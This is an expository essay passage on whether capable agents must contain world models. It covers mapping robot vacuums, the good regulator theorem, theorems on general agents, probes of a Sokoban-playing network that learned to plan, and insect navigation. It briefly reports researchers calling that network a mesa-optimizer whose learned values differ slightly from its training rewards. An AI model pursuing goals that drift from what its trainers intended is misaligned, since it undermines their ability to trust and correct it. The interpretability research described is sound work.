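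A map did not improve everything. The random robots were slow but covered the floor dependably, while two of the camera-guided robots missed a spot between a sofa, a wall and a bin in half of their runs. The third cleaned in narrower strips and reached that spot in all 11 of its runs. Mapping did not clearly reduce collisions either, as two of the camera-guided robots hit a test bin about as often as one of the random ones. The camera-guided robot with the fewest collisions slowed down near obstacles, which is the kind of work Gat gives to a controller.

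The seven models differed in their motors, sensors and cleaning patterns as well as in whether they had maps, so maps may not explain all of the threefold difference. The difference is consistent with Jones and Mass's estimate, though, and any floor-cleaning robot benefits from knowing which floor is already clean.

iRobot added a map to its own line in 2015. The Roomba 980 used a camera to build a map as it cleaned and crossed open floor in parallel lines, according to iRobot (2015). It could return to its base to recharge and then continue until it had cleaned a whole level of a home. The announcement gives no coverage figures that would allow a comparison with older Roombas. MIT Technology Review's *The Roomba Now Sees and Maps a Home* (2015) reports that the robot used its map only to make sure it had cleaned everywhere, and deleted it afterward. Its proximity sensors could still guide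 it if something covered the camera, such as a cat riding on top.

This map mostly recorded where the robot was and where it had been, which was enough to replace random movement with an orderly path. But the robot still could not be given tasks as Shakey could. Its software could not classify rooms, so the map alone did not enable the robot to follow an instruction to clean only the kitchen.

### Learned policies and learned predictions

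Gat's three parts were hand-written programs. Engineers can now train networks to do much of the same work, which makes the parts harder to separate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains how they are related.

A *policy* is the rule that selects the robot's next action. Zhu writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action *a* given the history *h* of the robot's observations and actions, and the task *g*. Unlike Tooth and Rocky III, a robot with such a policy takes the task as an input, so a person can change the task without changing the program. A learned policy can therefore be taskable without a separate planner, at least for tasks its training has prepared it for. This weakens one of the original arguments for adding a deliberator.

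A predictive model instead estimates p(o′ | h, a), the probability that the robot will next observe *o′* if it takes action *a*. It does the same job as Shakey's table of actions, except that it learns from data and gives probabilities. This is a world model in the strict sense. Zhu uses the term more broadly for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, including models that only predict how a video will continue.

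Suppose a robot has to move a cup near the edge of a table. It could use a predictive model to compare two actions. If the model gives a 30 percent chance that the cup will fall if pushed from the left and a 2 percent chance if pushed from the right, the robot pushes from the right. This is planning in the strict sense. A policy could produce the same push immediately, without comparing actions.

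Zhu points out that both kinds of network learn parts of a single joint probability, that of an action and the observation that follows it. If the task affects the next observation only through the action, this can be written as:

p(a, o′ | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a)

The same probability can be written as p(o′ | h, g) × p(a | h, o′, g). In this form, the robot predicts what it will observe as it carries out the task, then infers which action leads there. Recent systems called *world-action models* learn prediction and action together, sometimes in one network. Such a network combines work that Gat gave to separate parts, but it does not necessarily plan, because it may predict one future and produce one matching action without comparing alternatives.

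Engineers can also use a predictive model only during training, to generate simulated experience that a policy learns from. The finished robot can then run without the model, as a robot with a universal plan can. Zhu adds that the policy may implicitly contain some knowledge of how the world behaves, because effective decisions often require it.

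## The case that general competence requires a world model

Zhu remarks that a policy may implicitly contain some knowledge of the world. Several theorists have tried to prove the stronger claim that any machine above a certain level of competence must contain a model of its surroundings. If they are right, an engineer who leaves out the model either limits what the machine can do or ends up with a model anyway, implicit in how the machine reacts.

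### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove the claim in their title. They hoped to make model building compulsory for engineers and to tell brain researchers what a brain has to do.

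In their setup, the system is in some state, the regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. The best regulator is the one whose outcomes vary least, as measured by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more numerous and their probabilities more equal.

In any one state, all of a best regulator's responses must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could make its outcomes vary less by using the response that leads to the more common outcome more often, so it wouldn't be the best. A best regulator therefore needs only one response to each state, and the simplest best regulator uses only one.

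This is all that Conant and Ashby prove. They interpret the rule that links states to responses as a model of the system, and they acknowledge that a needlessly complex regulator can perform equally well without being such a model.

The rule can also be trivial. Suppose a regulator must keep the inside of a box dark in any weather. No regulator could be simpler or more successful than one that always keeps the lid shut. It responds the same way to sunshine, cloud and rain, but "always shut" still counts as a rule linking weather to responses, and therefore as a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues make this criticism in *General agents contain world models* (2025) and conclude that such a rule is not meaningful evidence of a model.

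Even a rule with varied responses only links the present state to an action. It does not predict the next state, so it is not a world model in the strict sense. In one of Conant and Ashby's own examples, ice-cold air blows past a cow, and the cow's blood warms without cooling first because nerves in its skin detect the cold and set off extra heating. A fixed response to cold skin is enough to produce what might look like foresight.

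The theorem's definition of success is also odd. It treats lower entropy in the outcome as better, so a heater that always keeps a room at 50 degrees counts as perfect, because the temperature never varies, even if the room should be warmer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

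### A model that the observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues repair the theorem by changing the definition of "model". Their version covers every machine that can keep a system within acceptable limits from at least one starting point. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a machine as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently.

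For example, suppose a thermostat with one bit of memory must keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off when the temperature rises to 24 and on when it falls to 20.

| Stored bit | Temperatures at which control keeps working | Belief an observer can attribute |
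|---|---|---|
| On | 20 to 23 | "The room is between 20 and 23" |
| Off | 21 to 24 | "The room is between 21 and 24" |

Each combination in the table leads to another one in the table, so the room stays within its limits indefinitely. The beliefs also change sensibly. Someone who thought the room was between 20 and 23 degrees would expect 21 to 24 after a minute of heating. If the thermometer then reads 24, the bit changes to "off", and the belief attached to "off" includes 24. This belief is less precise than it could be, but the theorem allows a machine to discard information.

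Virgo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so the observer can attribute only one belief to it, and that belief never changes. They call this model trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. Braitenberg's carts are somewhere in between.

The repaired theorem therefore applies to Brooks's robots, but it sets no minimum for how much the beliefs attributed to them must change. Virgo and colleagues stress that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the machine, and they do not conclude that engineers should start by building a model.

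### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider agents that can achieve many different goals, which is more demanding than keeping one thing steady. They present Brooks's thesis as the main argument for *model-free* agents, which learn to act without a built-in component for predicting the world. Their theorem implies that such an agent must have learned a predictive model anyway if it is competent at enough multi-step goals.

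The argument applies to a simple world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always observes the current state. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. Here a world model, in the strict sense, is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error.

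The simplest goals are to bring something about now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these in order, and its *depth*, *n*, is how many it contains. Goals can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

The *failure rate*, δ, measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 has to achieve it at least 60 percent of the time. A δ of 0 requires the agent to match the best possible one, and a δ of 1 requires nothing. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n* and never chooses at random.

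### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 percent of a robot's pushes, and someone wants to find out this figure just by giving the robot goals and watching what it does. The goal can offer two ways to succeed:

- flash a green light, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times
- flash a red light, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times

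The robot can't change how often the door opens, so it can only choose the more likely alternative, and the light shows which one it chose.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green when *k* reaches 7, which gives an estimate of 7 in 10. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result produces a complete model of the world.

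A less competent robot yields a less precise estimate. With a δ of 0.5, it may choose an alternative that has only half the better one's chance of success. It could flash green when *k* is 6, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, or red when *k* is 7. When *k* is 5 or 8, it must choose the better alternative. The switch must come at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

More pushes make the estimate more precise, because the proportion of openings varies less around the true probability. Each push adds two items to the goal, one for being at the door and pushing and one for the result. The light adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is never more than

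√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a result with a probability of 0.5, this gives:

| Goal depth *n* | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 5,001 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

The error limit at depth 2 is useless, since guessing 0.5 for every probability is never off by more than 0.5. The theorem matters only for agents that can handle fairly long goals. For them it is quite strong, because even an agent with a high failure rate must contain accurate estimates if it does not exceed that rate on long enough goals.

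Rare outcomes are an exception. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the limit on the error at depth 51 with no failures is 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent without having learned about some unlikely events.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then estimated the world's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average errors included these:

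| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals halved the error for the best-trained agents but made little difference for the least trained, presumably because those agents had little accurate knowledge to reveal.

At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model when the agents' average failure rate was low, so it may be useful for agents that do not meet the theorem's strict conditions.

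However, each of these agents had learned an explicit model from its training and used it to choose actions. The procedure did not have access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that someone can recover a model by watching an agent's choices. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

### Agents that need no model

But Richens and colleagues also prove that, in one sense, *myopic* agents do not need a world model. These are agents whose goals all concern what is true immediately after their next action. Someone who observes all the choices of a perfect myopic agent still can't put any limit on the probability of any particular result.

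Suppose a robot can push a cup from the left or the right, and its goal is for the cup to be upright a moment later. If the cup stays up 98 percent of the time when pushed from the left and 70 percent when pushed from the right, the robot should push from the left. It should do the same if the figures are 60 percent and 5 percent. The robot needs only the ranking of the two pushes, so its choice does not reveal either probability.

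The proof uses a hypothetical world in which every action has the same effects. No choice there is worse than another, so any pattern of choices is optimal, whatever the probability of a given result. A myopic agent's choices are therefore consistent with every value of that probability from 0 to 1.

The robot's choices contain some information about the world. If the robot is perfect and pushes from the left, then pushing from the right cannot be more likely to keep the cup upright. A myopic agent's policy can contain many such comparisons, but the agent does not need the probabilities that would let it work out the results of several actions in a row.

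The argument depends on longer goals because they can include bets on how often a single action will work, as in the sticky door example, whereas an immediate goal can only specify which results are acceptable.

The two theorems leave open whether an agent that can reach any single place on request needs a world model. The goal "get to the kitchen eventually" may take hundreds of moves, but it has a depth of 1 because it contains only one item. The theorem about general agents has no useful consequence at that depth, and the theorem about myopic agents covers only goals due at the next step.

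### Chance and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is less than 0.5. An agent with a δ of 0.5 could toss a coin whenever it had to choose between two alternatives, so its choices would reveal nothing. Allowing random choices also makes the estimates less precise. For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 51 and no failures, the error limit rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

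Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that work for agents that never choose at random. Suppose an action succeeds 20 percent of the time. A perfect agent would rather bet on seven failures in a row (a 0.21 chance) than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than on eight failures in a row (a 0.17 chance). These two choices alone show that the probability of success is between about 0.19 and 0.20.

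The most surprising extension is to worlds that the agent cannot fully observe, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will therefore eventually make the required number of attempts, without knowing when it has done so. Its only intelligent decision is its first action, for which it has to know which alternative is more likely.

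This explanation also suggests an objection to the original theorem. The goals in the proof are essentially questions about probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent that always answers them well has information about probabilities. A robot could be useful in many ways without being good at answering such questions. Richens and colleagues can reply that the goals are built from ordinary parts, such as going somewhere, doing something and getting a certain result, and that a fully general agent should be able to handle any combination of them. They also expect other sets of tasks to support the same conclusion. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theorem depend on a very demanding idea of generality.

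Cifuentes points out two changes that might weaken or overturn the extended result. If goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true states, an agent in a world where everything looks alike could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. If the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, moving at random would no longer be good enough, so the proof might fail.

### What the theorem implies for Brooks's robots

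The theorem about general agents covers agents that receive a goal and adjust their behavior to it. It does not apply to the robots that Brooks and his colleagues built. Herbert received no goals, and Squirt always hid in the dark. Allen's upper layer could accept a target from another module, but only one place at a time, so neither theorem covers it. These robots are therefore not counterexamples to the theorem about general agents, and it doesn't show that they contained models.

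The proof bears on Brooks's larger claim that his approach would cover human intelligence. People can pursue long and varied goals, including many they have never attempted. To the extent that they do so reliably, their behavior must contain a good deal of information about what their actions lead to. This information can be patchy, because the proof needs only a small set of goals for each probability. Someone may know what happens when they push a door but not when they adjust a gearbox.

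Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this removes a major reason for trying to avoid models. This is right if the aim is to avoid learning how the world works. But an engineer may only want to avoid designing a model and keeping it up to date, and the theorem doesn't rule that out, because training could produce the model as a by-product. The theorem also doesn't require the central, symbolic description that Brooks rejected. It limits what a reactive machine can achieve without information about the world, but doesn't specify how the machine must hold that information.

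### Three ways to contain a model

"The agent contains a world model" can mean at least three different things:

- **Recoverable:** someone could work out the model from the agent's choices.
- **Stored:** some identifiable part of the agent holds information about what its actions lead to.
- **Used to plan:** the agent uses that information to compare possible actions before it acts.

Suppose a robot acts from a very large table of reactions that lists the best first action for every version of the sticky-door goal. An observer could recover the door's probability from the robot's lights, but no part of the robot would predict what the door will do.

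Richens and colleagues prove that the model is recoverable, but say explicitly that they do not prove that the agent uses it to plan. They argue that the model must be present in a capable network's internal activity, since that activity determines the network's choices. The information as a whole must be there, but it could be spread over thousands of separate reactions, with no part of the network that predicts anything. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it stores a model or plans with one.

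### A network that learned to push boxes

The best-studied example is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. A shortsighted move can therefore make the puzzle unsolvable, unlike in the block-stacking task that Chapman's Blockhead solved.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained networks on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), without giving them a model of the game or a planning program. But each network had a memory laid out like the board, which it updated several times before every move. The networks rivaled agents that planned with explicit models. They also did better with extra time to process a puzzle. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that showing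 a network the opening position ten times before it moved raised its success rate by 4.7 percent.

This looked like planning, but a large collection of learned reactions might have had the same effect. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same kind, which they trained on 250 million moves. Its memory had three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board.

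They then used *probes*, small programs for reading specific information from a network's internal activity. One probe was meant to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto a square, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it could do little calculation itself. The probes did far better with the network's memory as input than with the board itself, which suggests that the network had already computed much of the answer.

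When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then a longer one replaced it before the player moved. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely.

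### Changing the plan

A network could hold a prediction of its moves without using it to choose them. To test whether the network used its predictions, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route, which it normally took, and a long one. They altered the network's memory, adding the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made random changes of about the same size.

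| Altered layer | Player takes long route | After random change | Box takes long route | After random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random changes varied a lot, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the intended changes worked much more often in every layer. This is strong evidence that the network acts on the stored routes, but weaker evidence that it evaluates them. For that claim, Bush and colleagues rely mainly on individual puzzles where a bad route disappeared.

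The timing of the network's learning also supports their interpretation. They tested versions saved during the first 50 million moves of training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its routes well.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a similar network and found a simpler way to read its plans. Its memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels. They inspected every channel and found 59 that marked future paths. A high number at a given square in one of these might mean that a box there will move right. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next cut the network's success rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Erasing only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, still cut it by 41.3 percent, so their greater number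 doesn't fully explain the difference.

They then traced how the network's fixed connections build a route:

1. Connections from the image of the board start short pieces of path at the boxes and targets.
2. Other connections extend each piece by a square at a time. If a box will move right from one square, they mark the next square to the right. Weaker connections turn corners, so the network tends to continue straight ahead.
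3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path that runs into an obstacle and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
4. When two routes lead away from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The connections in step 2 hold information about where a box will be after a push, much as Shakey's table of actions did. This information is stored in an identifiable place, and Taufeeque and colleagues call it part of a learned transition model, which is a world model in the strict sense.

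The researchers also used this knowledge to improve the network. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and on larger ones its paths faded before they connected. When they multiplied the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4, the network solved a puzzle on a 40 by 40 board.

The network also plans in the strict sense, because it computes where possible pushes lead, drops routes that fail and chooses between the rest before it moves. Its comparison of routes is crude because the path channels don't record a route's length, even though training penalized every step. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. They call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning, and note that the values it learned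 differ slightly from the rewards used to train it.

The results hold in more than one network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of connections in four others that they trained separately. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in a small version of the game Pac-Man.

The theorem about general agents does not imply these results, because a Sokoban network always has the same goal. Training on that one goal still produced a partial model and a way to plan with it, in a game where careless moves are often irreversible. Engineers call such a network "model-free" because they build no model into it, so the label is a poor guide to what it contains after training. But the learned model covers little more than movement and pushing on a grid, and the network's memory was laid out like the board from the start. Bush and colleagues leave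 open whether a general-purpose agent in a less convenient environment would also learn to plan.

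## Evidence from insects and spiders

Brooks took insects rather than people as his standard. Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton write in *Yesterday the Earwig, Today Man, Tomorrow the Earwig?* that building artificial intelligence modeled on insects and other simple organisms was a central goal of much of his career. Robots like Herbert show that a machine can do some of what insects do without a world model, but not how insects do it. To investigate that, biologists move an animal or change something around it in a way that would disrupt one kind of mechanism but not another.

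### Walking toward a song

A female cricket finds a mate by walking or flying toward a male's song, often past other singing males and sometimes in complete darkness. The song is a tone of 4 to 5 kilohertz in short, regular bursts called syllables, and females respond only if the syllables repeat at about the right rate. In *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, Webb and Harrison describe robots that use a single small circuit both to recognize the song and to locate its source.

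The structure of a cricket's ears helps it locate sound. The ears are on its legs and connected by air tubes, so sound reaches each eardrum from outside and, a moment later, from inside. The robot has two microphones 18 millimeters apart and a circuit that delays each signal by 53 microseconds and subtracts it from the other. Both the spacing and the delay correspond to a quarter of a wave at 4.7 kilohertz.

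When a sound comes from directly to the left, it reaches the right microphone a quarter of a cycle late. On the left side, the circuit delays the right signal by another quarter of a cycle, so the two waves are half a cycle apart and subtracting one from the other doubles the signal. On the right side, the circuit delays the left signal by a quarter of a cycle, so the two waves line up and cancel. The robot gets a large difference in loudness from two microphones less than an inch apart, without calculating an angle.

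The rest of the processing uses four simulated neurons. An auditory neuron on each side excites a motor neuron on the same side, which turns the robot that way, and also weakens the matching connection on the other side. A louder sound makes an auditory neuron fire sooner, so the robot turns toward the louder side. The connections weaken quickly with use and need a gap to recover, and a motor neuron fires only after several fresh bursts in quick succession. If the syllables come too fast, the connection never recovers, and if they come too slowly, the effect of one burst fades before the next arrives.

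Webb first tested a robot that could turn but not move forward, like a cricket on a treadmill. She played the tone at nine syllable intervals, from 18 to 82 milliseconds. The robot tracked the sound at intervals from 26 to 58 milliseconds, most closely between 34 and 50, and did not respond to the others. Crickets have much the same preference. The robot's circuit contains no stored song to compare with the incoming sound.

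Other behavior had persuaded some biologists that crickets must have a separate system for recognizing songs. When a song comes from directly overhead and so gives no direction, a cricket still turns as if tracking it. If a continuous tone then starts on one side, the cricket turns away from the tone. The robot did both. Slight differences between its two sides were enough to make it turn, and the continuous tone masked the song's rhythm on the side where the tone played, so only the other side responded. When two speakers played the same song, the robot headed for one of them, the louder one if the volumes differed.

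A larger robot that could cross a room used the circuit to find the speaker in 20 of 22 trials. Webb and Harrison then added another insect reflex, which keeps an animal on a straight course by turning it to counter any rotation of the whole view. Adding the two commands together failed because every turn toward the sound made the view rotate, and the reflex turned the robot back. An animal could solve this by predicting how its own turn will shift the view and canceling that part, which would take a small predictive model. The robot didn't need one because its sound circuit inhibited the reflex during each turn, much as one of Brooks's layers inhibits another. When the researchers made one motor run 20 percent too fast, the robot reached the speaker in only five of ten trials without the reflex, but tracked it about as well as before with the reflex on.

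This is stronger evidence than Connell's account of the coastal snail, because the researchers gave the robot the same tests as the animal. It still doesn't show that crickets use this circuit. A cricket has about 100,000 times as many neurons as the circuit, and Webb and Harrison claim only that the evidence so far does not require anything more complicated.

### The wasp at her burrow

A female digger wasp paralyzes a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and pulls it in. According to a story, if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and she will do this forty times if the experimenter keeps moving it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behavior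 that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. One of Fabre's wasps did repeat the routine forty times. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The next day, at a third site, Fabre again found a wasp that repeated the routine every time. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested a wasp of a related species on three days. She stopped making the extra inspection after four repeats on two of the days and after seven on the other.

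Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, passed the story on to cognitive scientists in a 1963 book. His likely source, a popular work on biology, gives the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name.

Jane Brockmann's 1985 test is the most systematic that Keijzer found. She moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. More than a third of these wasps kept going for as long as the test lasted, so the endless loop has some basis, but digger wasps do not generally behave this way. The visit may also have a purpose. Wasps of some species use it to turn around inside the burrow, and Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position kept it from getting stuck in the tunnel.

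The wasp's routine is a chain of triggers, like Herbert's can collecting. If someone kept taking the can away, Herbert could not distinguish the fifth attempt from the first. A wasp that changes her behavior after four repeats must have kept some trace of the earlier ones, although that trace could be just a response that weakens with use.

Digger wasps store much more information than this test shows. Keijzer describes a 1941 study in which Gerard Baerends and his wife followed wasps that each kept several nests at once. A wasp first visits a nest without bringing food, then returns with caterpillars. The couple replaced natural burrows with plaster ones so that they could change the contents before a visit. The contents the wasp found on that visit determined how much food she brought for the rest of that day and sometimes the next. She was acting on the state of more than one burrow at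 a time, without being able to see them.

### Keeping track of the way home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search for food more than 100 meters from the nest, on salt flats with almost no landmarks, and then run straight home. They do this by *path integration*, keeping a running total of the direction and distance they have traveled. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) explain that the ants get direction mainly from the sky, and distance from their steps and from the ground moving past their eyes.

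Suppose an ant walks 40 meters north and then 30 meters east. As vectors, with east first, the legs are (0, 40) and (30, 0), and their sum is (30, 40). The way home is the reverse, (−30, −40), which is √(30² + 40²) = 50 meters long and points about 37 degrees west of south. The ant has never walked that line, and it has to remember only the sum of the two legs to find it. Allen kept track of its progress toward a target in the same way.

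Moving the animal reveals the running total. If someone carries this ant 20 meters east before it starts for home, it should still run 50 meters in the same direction and then search 20 meters east of the nest. Desert ants make this kind of mistake even at the nest entrance. When experimenters carried ants there from a feeder, the ants hurried away in the direction that would have led home from the feeder, despite the smell of the nest and the nestmates running in and out. Voegeli and colleagues say that the total returns to zero only when the ant goes inside.

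A simple compass rule, such as heading south after finding food, could send ants in the home direction, but it would not determine how far they went. In *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience*, researchers caught ants at a feeder, halfway home or just outside the nest, with about 8, 4 or 0 meters left to run, and released them in an unfamiliar place. Ants with more distance left ran farther in the home direction. Those that knew the usual route ran a smaller share of the remaining distance than those that did not. *A dung beetle that path integrates without the use of landmarks* reports a closer match. When researchers moved beetles 50 centimeters to one side, or toward or away from the burrow, the place where the beetles searched shifted by about nine-tenths of that distance.

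The running total is a representation in the broad sense, because it stands for the position of the nest and can be wrong. But it adds up movements the animal has already made. An ant can follow it home without working out where any other walk would lead, so it is not a world model in the strict sense.

### A circuit that adds vectors

Neuroscientists have a fairly detailed proposal for how an insect brain keeps this total. It involves the central complex, a region in the middle of the brain that compares the direction the insect is facing with the direction it needs to go. Groups of cells there represent a vector as a wave of activity. For a vector of length *r* and direction θ, a cell with preferred direction φ has an activity of *r* cos(θ − φ) relative to its resting level. Adding two such waves cell by cell produces the wave for the sum of the two vectors.

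Four cells are enough to show this for the ant's trip:

| | North cell | East cell | South cell | West cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m north | 40 | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| 30 m east | 0 | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Sum | 40 | 30 | −40 | −30 |

The summed wave peaks 37 degrees east of north, the direction the ant has gone, and its lowest point gives the direction home.

Patel, Roberts and colleagues review the evidence for this proposal in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (2024). Experiments show that the central complex adds vectors, and a model based on the anatomy of bee brains can steer home by doing so. With one more type of cell for long-term storage, the model can also remember several places and take new shortcuts between them. Anatomists have found 15 to 20 cells with a suitable shape on each side of the bumblebee brain, but no one yet knows whether those cells store vectors.

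### Whether insects also have maps

*Unpacking the navigation toolbox* gives the usual minimum requirement for a cognitive map, which is that the animal must represent several places in a single coordinate system so that it can work out a path between any two of them. Psychologists have long treated taking a new shortcut between familiar places as the best sign of such a map.

Voegeli and colleagues showed that ants can take a shortcut without a map. They trained ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 meters from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 meters from the nest and 45 degrees to one side. The ants traveled in channels whose walls hid every landmark. The researchers then removed the food and opened a new channel that led from A in both directions. Of 60 ants, 40 searched farther on the side of B before first turning back, which would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Ants that knew only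 feeder A split almost evenly, with eight going to one side and nine to the other.

If A is due north and B is to the north-east, the ant's running total at A is (0, 4.5) and its stored vector for B is (4.0, 4.0). The difference, (4.0, −0.5), is the shortcut, about 4.1 meters long. The ant only needs to recall the vector for B and walk until its running total matches it. The narrow view of the sky in the channels distorted the ants' compass by a known amount that varied with the time of day. Their searches shifted toward where the distorted compass would have put B, which is good evidence that they were using vectors.

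Two vectors measured from the same nest arguably form a simple map, but Voegeli and colleagues hesitate to call them one because nobody has shown that an ant can recognize feeder A by sight and recall its coordinates. One possible test is to carry an ant from the nest to A, with its running total at zero, and see whether it heads for B. Preliminary tests of this kind in desert ants gave negative results.

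Bumblebees may have part of what the ants lack. Patel and colleagues trained bees with clipped wings to walk to a feeder in a plain arena, using polarized light from above as their compass. They then rotated the light by 90 degrees, which made the learned direction home wrong, and the bees gradually learned the new one. Next, the researchers carried the bees to the feeder, so the bees had no outward trip from which to work out the way home. Most of their walks still followed the new direction, though they sometimes searched where the old one led. The bees had therefore recalled a stored vector at a familiar feeder, and had kept at least two. Patel and colleagues suggest that bees could link many such vectors into a "vector map" without a single overall picture, but they did not test whether bees do.

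The dispute is liveliest over honeybees, which fly over large areas. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, uses radar tracking to argue that bees combine remembered aerial views with compass directions into a network of places. Menzel and Galizia (2024), in *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation*, acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish such a map from a separate homing vector attached to each familiar view, but they prefer the map as the simpler and more flexible explanation.

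Results from 2025 leave the matter open. Egelhaaf and Lindemann (2025), in *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, find convincing evidence that bees take shortcuts across a landscape they know, but no conclusive evidence that any insect uses path integration in flight. Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025), in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, sent bees through a 2-meter tunnel that pointed up to 45 degrees away from a feeder 12.4 meters from the hive. When the bees left the tunnel, they turned back toward the food, on average by about the right angle. After a 45-degree detour, a bee resuming its original compass direction would turn 45 degrees, and one heading straight for the feeder would turn 52. The bees' directions varied too much to show which they were doing, although a few bees tested on several detours seemed to aim for one place.

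Vectors and remembered views, then, account for the known behavior of desert ants, so no map is needed to explain it. A map is a reasonable hypothesis for honeybees, but a simpler explanation is still possible. Engineers have also shown how much a robot can do without a map. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* describes a robot that uses path integration to learn to estimate the direction and distance of home from what it sees.

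### A spider chooses a detour

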